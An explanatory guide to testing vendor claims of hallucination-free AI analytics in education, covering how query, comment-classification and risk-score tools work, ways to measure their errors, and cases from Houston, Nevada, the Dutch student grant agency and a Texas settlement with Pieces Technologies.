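# Checking vendor claims of hallucination-free AI analytics in education

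## What AI analytics software does and why its output cannot all be checked by hand

AI analytics software uses artificial intelligence to produce figures, summaries or predictions from an institution's data. In education, the institution is usually a college, university or school system, and the data are its student records (enrolments, grades, credits, attendance) and students' survey comments. Deans, advisers and planning staff use the results to decide which courses to expand, which complaints to act on and which students to call. Some vendors say their products do not hallucinate, which roughly means that they do not make things up. How reliable that claim is depends on how the product works, and products work in quite different ways.

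Some AI analytics tools answer typed questions about education records, some sort and summarise comments, and some score students for risk. The first two kinds use a language model for certain steps. A language model is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and it writes text by predicting likely next words. Risk scoring does not have to use one.

### From a typed question to a sentence

Suppose a dean types: how many of last fall's first-year students came back this fall? The records sit in a database, which responds to queries. A query is an instruction, usually in the language SQL, that selects and calculates data. A few years ago the dean would have asked an analyst to write it. Now a language model writes it, and for this question it might produce something like this:

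```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.student_id)
FROM enrollment a
JOIN enrollment b ON a.student_id = b.student_id
WHERE a.term = 'Fall 2025' AND a.level = 'First-year'
  AND b.term = 'Fall 2026';
```

The instruction selects everyone who appears as a first-year in fall 2025, keeps those who appear again in fall 2026, and counts each person once. The database runs the instruction and returns a number, say 3,412. The language model then puts the number into a sentence for the dean. The counting is ordinary calculation and gives the same result every time on the same data. The language model chooses what to count and how to word the result.

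The University of California San Diego has published an unusually detailed account of such a system, a "data agent" for TritonGPT, the set of AI assistants it built for its staff and students. *Ushering in a New Era of AI-Driven Data Insights at UC San Diego* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), by three of the university's technology staff, follows a question about research spending over three quarters, broken down by funding source. The software identifies the period, the kind of data and the breakdown. A language model then writes the SQL, using a list that links everyday terms such as "research spending" to database fields. The system checks what the user has permission to see, and the database returns the figures. If the request is unclear, the software asks a follow-up question. Other language models review the output. The plan was to launch with finance data and add student data later. UC San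 Diego's *TritonGPT Feature Updates*, a list of deployed features that runs to September 2026, includes no such launch, so the data agent is best treated as a published design. Analysts there do have an assistant that tells them where to find a given field in the data, according to UC San Diego's *Analytic Support via TritonGPT*.

Theia Analyst is a commercial product of the same type. The company HelioCampus launched it in October 2025 for enrolment managers, student-success staff, programme chairs and institutional researchers (who produce a university's official statistics). According to HelioCampus' *Introducing Theia Analyst* (2025), users can open the SQL behind an answer, and administrators can review a record of conversations. That record is part of an audit trail, which stores each question, the query or steps run, the data version, the software version and the answer. Some tools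 give the language model less to do. The Report Agent in Navigate360, a student-support system from the US company EAB, helps staff choose the filters for a report but cannot draw charts, according to EAB's *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025).

### From student comments to a summary

Software that analyses student comments sorts them before it generates any text. The University of Queensland's *Student Experience AI Dashboard* describes a tool the university built to analyse thousands of open-ended answers to a national student survey. A classifier, a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, sorts the comments into five themes, including teaching quality and learning resources. It learns from a small number of labelled examples, and a human expert oversees the topics. Ordinary code then counts the comments in each theme and charts them by faculty, programme or year. Finally, a user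 selects a programme or a group of students, and in under two minutes the tool generates short briefing papers on what students liked, what they wanted changed and what the university should do. The recommendations are matched to the university's policy library.

MLY, from the Montreal company Explorance, does much the same as a commercial service. Explorance's *Welcome to MLY* describes the classifier as a set of neural networks; subject experts chose the starting topics, and human annotators reviewed the results on hundreds of thousands of comments. The *User Guide to the MLY dashboard* from the University of St Andrews, an Explorance customer, says the classifier there uses ten topics, each split into sub-topics, and marks comments as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or not explicit. One sample comment in the guide describes the support as solid and the workload as uneven. A classifier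 might reasonably tag it with academic support and workload and mark it as mixed, adding one to each of those counts. Many comments are harder to classify. Explorance's *Introducing MLY 3.1* (2025) gives the example of someone answering "nothing" when asked what a manager should improve. Earlier versions scored that answer as neutral, but version 3.1 uses the question as context and scores it as positive.

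Explorance's *Why choose MLY?* contrasts its comment tool, MLY, with ChatGPT and states that MLY "does not create anything new". That fairly describes a classifier, which can only assign labels from its list, but it does not cover MLY's written summary. Explorance's *MLY master release notes* date the summary to version 3.0, and version 3.1 uses large language models for it. A buyer told that a comment tool is not generative should ask whether that applies to the labels or the written summary.

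### From student records to a risk score

A risk score is a predicted chance that a student will fail, leave or not graduate, and a system that issues such scores is an early warning system. The method is older than language models and easier to write down. In EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), prepared for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the company describes taking the records of degree-seeking students who had started between 2006 and 2018, together with what became of them, and fitting a set of logistic regressions. A logistic regression gives every item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

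score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about one student, such as grade average or credits attempted this term. The b's are the weights that best fit the past students. EAB's regressions are "penalized", which means that the fitting procedure keeps weights small unless the data strongly support large ones, so that the model does not fit the quirks of a few old cohorts. If a student's total z is 0.85, the score is 0.70. Higher scores are better. About seven in ten students with a score of 0.7 should persist to the next term, so their risk of leaving is 0.3. EAB uses different regressions for students at different stages. At Milwaukee, high-school grade average had a substantial weight for new students and little for those close to finishing.

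Advisers mostly see a level rather than the score. EAB's *Using Navigate Analytics* (2022) describes the last step before display as converting scores into low, medium or high "support levels". The cut-offs are a choice. EAB's *The SSPM According to Clemson* (2018) puts them at 0.5 and 0.69 for Clemson University, and these cut-offs classified 8.9% of its current students as high risk and 6% as moderate risk.

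None of this involves a language model. Navigate360 does include OpenAI language models, but they run in separate agents that draft messages, help build reports and give staff an overview of a student. An adviser using the product can therefore see both a regression score and text generated by a language model about the same student, and the two need different checks.

CampusLens, from the US consultancy CampusWorks, also makes predictions. According to CampusWorks' *CampusLens*, a data scientist builds models for each college from its student records, online course system and other sources, and staff receive new results and suggested actions every week. One part of the software flags students at risk of withdrawing within the next seven days, according to CampusWorks' *Prevent Attrition. Improve Retention* (2026). CampusWorks' *Decisive Leaders Need Reliable Student Outcomes* reports that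 Central New Mexico Community College was among the first institutions to deploy CampusLens.

### Hallucination and the faults that resemble it

A hallucination is an output stated as fact that the data do not support. The consultancy EY's *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments* (2026) gives an example in which a user supplies an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and gets back a summary in which the regulator rejected it. In the dean's case, the software might write 3,421 when the database returned 3,412. It might also give the right number but add that a new advising centre brought the students back, when no record mentions one.

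Software companies often mean something narrower by "hallucination". Coveo's *AI hallucination*, a help page from a search-software vendor, limits the term to nonsensical or inaccurate text that a generative language model creates. Under that definition, a classifier that files a parking complaint under teaching quality has made an error but has not hallucinated, because it wrote no text.

Three other faults produce wrong answers even though the answers come from real records. In each case, the error arises while the records are being processed.

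The simplest kind of error is a wrong calculation. Suppose the enrolment table has one row per course and the query doesn't tell the database to count each student only once. The database then counts every pairing of a fall 2025 course with a fall 2026 course. A student who took four courses each fall is counted sixteen times, and the dean's figure of 3,412 becomes about 55,000. Such errors can happen without AI. For example, Explorance's release notes list a repaired fault in which cancelling an analysis and restarting it could load the same data more than once and put duplicates in the reports.

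If a definition is wrong, the software can do the arithmetic correctly and still count the wrong thing. The query above counts anyone who returned in fall 2026, including a student who came back for a single evening class. If the university's official figure covers only full-time students, the dean's figure measures something different. Vendors know about this problem. HelioCampus has customers write their rules into a semantic layer, a written set of definitions that tells the software what the data fields mean, and Instructure's *Intelligent Insights Release Notes* (2025) announce a library of institution-specific information for the AI in its "Ask Your Data" tool to use.

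The remaining fault is misinterpreting a correct figure. University of Nottingham's *Thanks for your feedback* (2025), a news item about a student survey, describes the 36% of comments that were positive as "the majority", wording that either a person or a program could have written. Another 21% were negative, 16% were mixed and 27% were not explicit. Positive comments were the largest group, but nearly two thirds of the comments fell outside it. Every percentage may be correct, but a reader who remembers only the word "majority" will remember something false.

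These faults are usually silent errors, wrong answers that look normal and come with no warning, often because the computation ran without failing. A product could keep a promise never to hallucinate in Coveo's sense and still give the dean a badly wrong number. The word "hallucination" fits risk scores even less well. A score of 0.7 is a probability, so one student's outcome that goes against it doesn't show that the software made anything up.

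### How much there is to read

The obvious way to check a summary is to read what it summarises, but this can take months. When Nottingham bought MLY, its chief business intelligence officer said in an Explorance announcement (2024) that it had around 24,000 undergraduates and 10 free-text questions per survey, and that classifying the comments would now take minutes instead of weeks. If every student answered every question, there would be 240,000 comments. At 15 seconds each, one person would need 1,000 hours to read them, or about 27 weeks of full-time work.

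The actual survey fell far below that maximum. Nearly 20% of eligible students took part in 2025, and they left just over 9,700 comments, which one person could read in about 40 hours. Reading every comment at Nottingham was therefore possible, if tedious, which gives some reason to doubt a vendor's remark that nobody could ever do it. Some comment sets are larger. Explorance's *LJMU Accelerates NSS Analysis* (2025) reports 38,000 comments at Liverpool John Moores University, or about 158 hours of reading. Advance HE, a UK higher-education charity, published an analysis of three national surveys from 2021 that covered more than 250,000 comments from 104 universities.

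Checking also takes longer than reading. To confirm that 21% of the comments were negative, someone has to decide whether each one is negative, keep a tally, and settle the doubtful cases. At a minute per comment, Nottingham's 40 hours would become about 160, and that would check only one set of counts. A dashboard like Queensland's writes a new summary for any combination of faculty, programme, year and topic that a user selects, and a question-answering tool accepts any question a user types. Staff cannot check all of these outputs in advance because most of them do not exist until a user asks for them.

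Student records are even harder to check by hand. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT Architecture Webinar* (2024) puts the university's data collections at 14 billion rows, with more than 15,000 columns. Reading one row a second would take over 440 years. For risk scores, EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018) mentions more than 40 predictive features, which comes to about a million values for 25,000 students. A staff member who read them all would still not know which students were going to leave, so volume is not the main obstacle to checking the scores.

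### What a test can establish

Testers try to answer a narrower question about the outputs instead of confirming every one, as exhaustive checking would require. Each type of product has such a question that is practical to answer.

An analyst who doubts a single figure, such as the 3,412, can write a separate query and compare the results. This takes the same few minutes whether the table has ten thousand rows or ten million, because the database does the counting. The query needs to be separate because rerunning the software's own SQL shows only whether the language model copied the number correctly into its sentence. If that SQL wrongly counts evening students, the second run will count them too. A product that displays its SQL makes checking easier for people who can read SQL, but few deans can. Recomputing one answer also doesn't show whether the next one will be right, so a buyer needs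 a set of questions with independently established answers before drawing any conclusion about the product as a whole.

For comment labels, the useful measure is the error rate, the share of labels that are wrong. Someone draws 300 comments at random from the 240,000, assigns a theme to each without looking at the software's choice, and then compares the two sets of labels. A label counts as wrong if the human reader chose a different theme, so if 30 differ, the error rate is around 10%. At a minute per comment, the labelling takes five hours. The margin of error depends mostly on how many comments the reader sampled and hardly at all on how many there were to begin with, which makes testing practical on large collections. The main weakness is the human label, since two careful readers will sometimes disagree about what a student meant.

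Predictions can be checked only by waiting for the outcome or by testing them on past cases. At Clemson, EAB applied its score bands to past students and found that 28.1% of those in the high-risk band had graduated, against 58% in the moderate band and 92.6% in the low-risk band. The bands ranked the groups correctly, though more than a quarter of the high-risk students graduated. These results don't show whether the score was right for a particular student, because a student who scores 0.7 and leaves may be one of the three in ten expected to leave. The comparison therefore works only on groups. It should also use students whose records were not used to fit the model, as EAB's report for Milwaukee did with a set it had held back. Outsiders can run such tests too if they have the data. *Big Data on Campus*, in Education Next, describes a test of six predictive models on the records of Virginia's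 community colleges, done partly to see whether the complicated models beat the simple ones.

### Explanations and advice

Much of what these products write is descriptive or explanatory text rather than figures, labels or predictions. A sample summary in the St Andrews guide reports that students found the workload overwhelming, then names a "root cause", a disconnect between the available resources and their effect on the workload. A reader can check the complaint against the students' comments, but no count of comments will confirm the root cause, because students can describe what bothered them without knowing why it happened.

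Nick Potkalitsky, who writes about AI for teachers and school leaders, thinks the problem is more basic. *When AI “Analyzes” Your Students* (Potkalitsky, 2025) compares a traditional rule, which flags anyone who misses more than a fifth of school days, with a generated report on students' "engagement trajectories". Staff can trace the rule's result to the days missed. If they ask the AI tool why it named a student, it generates more text, which is itself a prediction of what an explanation should sound like. This criticism applies to tools that pass student data straight to a language model and ask for an analysis, and to the explanatory prose that other products add to their numbers. It does not apply to all AI analytics, because a database did count the dean's students, and a logistic regression has weights that someone can print out.

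Printed weights are also of limited use. EAB warns Milwaukee that a variable's place on the list of predictors does not mean that it causes anything, and that the leading predictors may change from one version of the model to the next even when the data are similar. An adviser who reads "credits attempted" on a student's profile learns what moved the score, but not whether a lighter or heavier load would help that student.

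Recommendations, which Theia Analyst, CampusLens, MLY and Queensland's dashboard all produce in some form, are even harder to check. A reviewer can check whether a recommendation's figures are right, whether the policy it cites exists and means what the text implies, and whether the students it describes made the complaint it attributes to them. But a recommendation to offer more tutoring can pass all these checks and still be poor advice, because its value depends on what the tutoring would change. Stored records alone cannot show that. A college can find out by offering the tutoring to some students but not to similar ones, and comparing their results after at least a term.

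## Deciding how much checking each use needs

Staff cannot test every answer that AI analytics software gives, and most answers will not matter much. It makes sense to first rank the decisions that depend on the answers. Four questions are enough for this. What does the institution decide based on the answer? Who is harmed if the answer is wrong? Would anyone notice the error? Can the institution reverse the decision before the harm is done?

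The questions about the decision and the harm set a starting level. A use starts at level 1 if a wrong answer would only waste some staff time. It starts at level 2 if people outside the office will rely on the answer, or if the answer affects who gets help. It starts at level 3 if the answer counts against an identifiable person, school or department that could lose a job, money or a place. The level rises by one, to a maximum of 4, if a wrong answer would probably go unnoticed or if nobody could reverse the decision in time. Averaging the four answers would be a mistake, because a mild answer could then offset a grave one. The lines between levels are a matter of judgement, and an institution can draw them elsewhere, preferably before a vendor's demonstration.

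### Four uses, ranked

Suppose a department head wants a draft chart of enrolment by course for Monday's meeting. This use is level 1, because a wrong bar would waste ten minutes of the meeting, and the people there teach those courses and would probably spot an absurd number. But someone may paste the chart into a budget request months later, when nobody remembers that it was an unchecked draft. Each new use of a figure therefore needs its own ranking.

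A figure for an accreditor, the outside body that certifies a college's quality, starts at level 2 because the accreditor relies on it and cannot see the student records. If the figure is the dean's count of returning students, a planning office that compares it with last year's would catch an error like 55,000 at once, though it might miss a few evening students who should not be in the count. The college can also file a correction, though that would be somewhat embarrassing. Level 2 is therefore about right if the college has reported the figure before, but a new figure has no earlier value to compare it with and belongs at level 3. Either way, an analyst can recompute a single figure in minutes, so there is little reason to skip the check.

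Using risk scores to allocate advisers' time also starts at level 2, since the scores are used to direct help and nobody is punished. It moves to level 3 because missed students are hard to notice. An adviser who calls a student who turns out to be fine can easily recognize the false alarm. But when a student who needs help isn't flagged, nobody calls, and neither the student nor the adviser learns of the error before grades come in, when the term is already over.

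A sanction or a loss of money rates at least level 3, and usually level 4. If a college withdraws a scholarship because the software reports too few credits, the student will notice the letter but may not be able to tell that the credit count is wrong, and the rent may fall due before an appeal is heard. A staff member's signature on the letter does not lower the level unless that person has the means and the authority to disagree with the software.

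### Houston's teachers

In 2011–12 the Houston school district began rating teachers partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had raised students' test results. The scores came from EVAAS, a system the district licensed from the software company SAS. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins noted in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (2012) that EVAAS was promoted as "the most robust and reliable" system available. Amrein-Beardsley later gave expert evidence for Houston teachers who sued the district.

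In outline, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might have moved it:

index = (growth of the teacher's students − average growth) / standard error

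An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five ratings. Suppose a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average. Dividing by a standard error of 1.50 gives an index of −2.00 and the second-lowest rating, while dividing by 1.49 gives −2.01 and the lowest rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between a fifth and a quarter of the teachers it rated ineffective left in each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14, far below the 85% the goal implied.

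Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The teachers could not recompute their scores because SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and withheld them, even from the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to, and that a teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores either. Even a proven mistake would not be corrected promptly. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results.

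On 4 May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. It denied the request on one claim, procedural due process, which is the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. The court drew on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case whose factors include the risk of a mistaken loss and the probable value of extra safeguards. An institution deciding how much checking each use needs has to weigh similar factors.

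The closest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court still found that inadequate. Houston's teachers had general guides to EVAAS, which were no better for checking whether a particular score was right. The district also argued that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The judge wrote that, given the district's official targets, it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score.

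The teachers lost their other claims. The judge held that the law lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness as measured by tests. So the court did not find that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. The surviving claim was that teachers could not check whether SAS had used the right data and calculated their scores correctly. The two sides settled before trial in October 2017, after the district had ended its SAS contract in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice stopped Houston from dismissing teachers over value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

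### Nevada's at-risk students

Nevada pays school districts extra for students it considers "at-risk". In 2022–23 it counted students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The next year it switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies its student-record system. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's school funding commission, describes Nevada as the first state to put a machine-learning score in its funding formula. The software takes about 70 data points on each student, including grades, attendance and behaviour, and estimates the student's chance of graduating on time from the outcomes of similar past students. Education Week (2024) reported that the score ranges from 50 to 150 and can change daily. Each October the state identifies the students in the lowest fifth, which in the first year meant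 a score of 72 or below.

The number of students who brought in at-risk money fell from 271,618 to 63,049, according to figures from the Nevada Department of Education. Most of that drop is weak evidence about the score's accuracy. The department's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* explains that state law defines at-risk students as the 20% of students most in need of help to graduate, so even a flawless prediction would have produced a short list. The score put 97,395 students on the list, and the state then left out those who already brought in more money through special education or as English learners.

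Total funding nearly tripled, from $66.9 million to $197.8 million, and the average per counted student rose from about $250 to about $3,140. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, gained more than $113 million. Those that lost money were mostly smaller. Elko County's share fell from $1.62 million to $1.13 million, and then to $0.93 million a year later. Humboldt County lost 30% in the first year and Churchill County 13%. At Mater Academy of Nevada, a charter school (publicly funded but independently run), the count fell from 1,951 students to 45 and funding fell from $470,351 to $141,213. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, testified about a school where every student qualified for free or reduced-price lunch but only one qualified for the new money.

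Some errors in Nevada's at-risk funding numbers did not come from the algorithm. One version of the state's table lists 552 at-risk students in Elko, 631 of whom brought in money, which is impossible. Another version, with the same statewide total, has 361 instead of 631, so someone probably swapped two digits. In January 2024, Clark County mistakenly used the old lunch measure to estimate its schools' budgets. According to KTNV's *CCSD parent says cut to at-risk funding affecting students*, parents at one elementary school learned in September that it had lost more than $200,000. The school covered the gap from its savings.

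Schools had little chance of checking the score itself. The Nevada Independent reported that some principals did not know which factors went into it, so they could not be sure they were recording the right data. They also did not know how the factors were weighted. Responsibility was also split. The founder of Infinite Campus told Education Week that the company makes the number as accurate as it can but is not qualified to recommend a funding cut-off. Nevada still kept the percentiles that the company had laid out.

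The list also changed quickly. In one year 47% of the students on it dropped off, according to slides from the Nevada Department of Education. Some had moved or graduated, but 16,984 dropped off because their scores had risen. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* lists changes of address among the inputs. Without the weights, a school cannot tell whether a student's score rose because the extra help worked or because the family stopped moving house.

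The state has been reconsidering ever since. Its school funding commission voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit. A 2025 law allows the State Board of Education to change the measure starting in the 2026–27 school year, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025). At the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025) in October, members asked staff to model alternatives such as counting low-income students who are behind on tests, and one member wanted the data published. That autumn, Clark County received $36.2 million less in at-risk funding than it had projected. It used central funds to protect school budgets, according to Clark County School District's *2025-26 School Budgets* (2025). The limit was still in the law in May 2026, when the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed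 its removal among four possible subjects for a bill.

### The Dutch student grants

Secrecy and complexity made the Houston and Nevada scores hard to check, but a rule simple enough to apply by hand can also do harm for years. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) scored students on the risk that they were receiving grants improperly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule, which had three inputs and gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students and used the scores in deciding whom to check.

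A student who knew the rule could have worked out their score and found it correct. That check would not have revealed that DUO was rating students with a non-European migration background as high risk more often than others, because origin was not one of the inputs. Finding the difference required comparing results across the whole student population, which the organisation Algorithm Audit did in 2023 using grouped figures on students' origins from the national statistics office.

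Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, then tested whether an auditor could find the same problem without data on origin. They used the records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their program starts with all students in one group, picks the group in which the risk classifications vary most, splits it in two, and repeats. The resulting group with the most high-risk classifications contained more vocational students and more students living close to their parents, which matched the disadvantaged groups from the earlier audit. The method could help a college that may not hold data on ethnicity, though it only suggests where people should look.

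The disparity had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, which is unequal treatment caused by an apparently neutral rule, and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

### What carries over to language models

None of these systems was a language model, so SAS, Infinite Campus and DUO could each have truthfully promised that their scores contained no hallucinations in the narrow sense of invented text. That promise would not have helped any teacher, school or student.

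A student who loses a scholarship over a wrong credit count is no better off than a Houston teacher if the college cannot show how the software got the number. A vendor's trade secrets can prevent the college from showing this, so access is a matter for the contract. The Dutch case shows that being able to recompute one person's result is not enough, because a correctly applied rule can still treat a group unfairly.

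Newer software is in some respects easier to check than EVAAS was. If a tool displays its SQL, an analyst can see how it produced an answer, whereas Houston's teachers could not see how their scores were calculated. The analyst can also correct one student's credit count without changing anyone else's, while correcting one teacher's EVAAS score could change other teachers' scores. But a fixed formula gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, whereas a language model may write a different query when someone rewords the question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a later one will be correct. Unless the tool keeps an audit trail, nobody may be able to reconstruct the answer that led to a decision.

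### The case for using scores

There are still good reasons to use scores. An adviser responsible for 500 students has to choose whom to call. Without a score, the choice may depend on who comes to the office or whom the adviser remembers, and students get missed that way too. A formula at least gives two students with identical records the same score.

Nevada's old measure, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, was also crude. Tanner and colleagues found that 82% of the state's students qualified, so it did little to identify those in most need. A stricter low-income measure would still cover about 140,000 students, compared with roughly 60,000 under the score, according to minutes from the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). With a fixed budget, a shorter list means more money for each student on it. The score seems to identify struggling students, since 60% of those it marked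 as at-risk were at the lowest level in English tests, compared with 26% of the rest. This is modest support, because academic performance is one of the score's inputs.

People also make mistakes, as Clark County's budget error showed. Comparing a score with the judgements it replaces, on the same cases, would show which makes fewer mistakes. Houston did not even audit its scores. Tanner and colleagues assumed that Nevada's score was accurate without testing it. The score marked 46% of Black students and 9% of white students as at-risk, but those rates alone cannot show whether it was right about either group. Consistency does not show that a score makes fewer mistakes either, since DUO applied the same rule for over a decade.

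The comparison also needs human judgements that are independent of the score. Houston's teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with EVAAS scores, which the district denied. If supervisors did align them, agreement between the ratings and the scores would be very little evidence that the scores were accurate.

The argument for using a score is strongest at level 3, where it helps an adviser decide whom to call first and the adviser can still call anyone else. It is much weaker at level 4, where staff have fewer cases and more time for each, and someone can lose a job because of a mistake.

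### Minimum checks

Each level in the table adds to the checks above it wherever they apply.

| Level | Typical use | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft chart for a meeting | Someone who knows the data compares the main figures with a known total, such as last year's count. The chart carries the label "unchecked draft". |
| 2 | Figure for an accreditor | An analyst recomputes the figure with a separate query, using the official definition, and keeps the query, the date of the data and the result. |
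| 3 | Allocation of advisers' time | Before use, staff test the scores on past students whose outcomes they know and count missed students and false alarms, overall and by student group. Each term, advisers also contact a random sample of unflagged students. |
| 4 | Sanction or loss of money | Before the decision, staff recompute the individual result from the original records. The person affected sees the data and the rule and has time to challenge them. Someone with authority to reject the result makes the decision. If staff cannot recompute the result, the institution does not use it as grounds. |

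## Turning a sales claim into one that can be tested

Once a college has ranked its uses, it can examine the vendor's promise, which is often too vague for any test to disprove.

K12 Insight, a US company that is changing its name to Onflo, sells school districts a chatbot that answers questions from families and staff. Its *Generative AI beyond the classroom* advertises accurate responses "without hallucinations" and gives two reasons: the chatbot uses only information that the district supplied, and it cites its sources. Both safeguards are useful. A parent who asks when term starts can check the date in the cited calendar. But if the district has left last year's calendar in the system, the chatbot may give the wrong date and cite that calendar as its source. The chatbot can also misread a page that it cites correctly.

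That chatbot answers from documents and does not analyse student records, so it is only loosely comparable to AI analytics. Theia Analyst does query records, and HelioCampus makes a bolder promise about it, telling buyers to rest assured that "every answer is accurate". In support, HelioCampus offers confidence indicators, linked sources and customisable definitions, as well as the visible SQL. These features could be very useful to an analyst, but if every answer were accurate, nobody would need confidence indicators or the record of conversations for monitoring accuracy that the same product page advertises. The promise is probably best read as a slogan. Explorance's claim that its comment tool creates nothing new is different, because it describes how the tool works and not how often it is right.

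### What these claims leave open

Someone who wanted to test "every answer is accurate" would first have to decide what one answer is. This matters more than it seems to. Tortus, a company whose software drafts clinical notes for doctors, reports in Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* that a new correction step raised the share of hallucination-free notes from 34% to 86%. Counting whole notes is strict, because one bad statement spoils the note. Suppose that each note contains 20 statements and that errors fall on them independently. If a share p of statements is wrong, then

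share of clean notes = (1 − p)²⁰

If each note makes 20 statements, each with the same independent chance of being hallucinated, then 34% of notes will be clean when that chance is about 5.3%. A vendor could then have sold the old software as "95% accurate" by counting statements, even though two notes in three contained a hallucination. For 86% of notes to be clean, the chance must be about 0.75%. The figure of 20 is invented, but counting statements hides the same problem in any output that makes several of them, such as a paragraph about enrolment with six figures in it.

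The next gap is what counts as an error. A vendor may count only errors it considers serious, or only invented text, which leaves out figures based on a wrong definition. Somebody also has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether "about 3,400" is correct when the database holds 3,412.

An error rate also applies only to the questions and data used to measure it. Nearly any product can report total enrolment, but far fewer will correctly calculate the return rate of transfer students who changed programme. A vendor's tidy demonstration database won't contain the three codes that a college has used for "withdrawn" since 2009.

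A testable claim also specifies who or what decides whether an output is a hallucination. Vendors sometimes rely on their own staff, on an automated checker (a second program, often another AI model, that judges the first one's output) or on the rate of customer complaints. Complaints are the weakest of these, since users do not report errors they don't notice. An automated checker also misses some errors. Tortus reports that its software removes 93% of *detected* hallucinations, a figure that leaves out whatever the detector missed.

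The version matters because a vendor can replace the language model inside a product without changing the product's name. The results of a test in March may no longer apply in June.

Software can decline to answer. Suppose it gets 200 questions, answers 150 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. The vendor can truthfully report 75% accuracy or a 5% error rate, based on all the questions asked, or 94% accuracy, based only on the questions answered. A product could reach an error rate of zero by refusing everything, but counting every refusal as an error would be unfair, because declining is often right, particularly when the records cannot answer the question.

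### The same claim with the blanks filled

Here is "every answer is accurate" rewritten for an imaginary product, with invented numbers:

> The test of version 4.2 used the student records of 1 October 2026 and 300 questions drawn at random from those that staff sent to the college's planning office last year. Two college analysts worked out the correct answers beforehand. They found that 9 of the tool's answers contained at least one wrong figure or unsupported statement, and that it declined 15 questions.

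This claim is weaker advertising, but another analyst could repeat the test to check it. The error rate is 3% of the questions asked, or 3.2% of the answers given. "Wrong figure" covers a figure that is wrong for any reason, including a wrong definition. To make a promise about future answers instead, a vendor can replace the count of 9 with a limit and keep everything else.

The rewritten claim sounds worse than the original, so a buyer comparing two products should remember that a vendor that measured its errors will look less impressive than one that didn't.

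### One severe hallucination in 100,000

A precise number can be as hard to test as a slogan. Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that the software had written more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. It said it guaranteed the low rate by contract.

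Later advertising claimed a much lower rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. In a million summaries, the 2023 claim allows for up to 1,000 severe hallucinations and the later one for up to 10. The company had said in 2023 that its rate was improving rapidly, so the software may have become a hundred times better, but the percentages alone cannot show that. Supporting the later figure would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

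The advertised rate also depended on how hallucination was defined. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes a broad description of hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". The advertised rate of 1 per 100,000 covered only severe hallucinations, so a hospital that read it as the overall error rate would have misunderstood it.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces and announced an agreement with the company on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to the announcement (Texas Attorney General, 2024). Paxton's office alleged that Pieces had made deceptive claims, but said only that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety.

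The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking to follow the law, and it carried no financial penalty. According to the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it runs for five years and requires Pieces to clearly disclose what any metric it advertises means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also give customers documentation on the data or models used in training, the product's intended uses, its known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks, and the kinds of misuse that make wrong outputs more likely.

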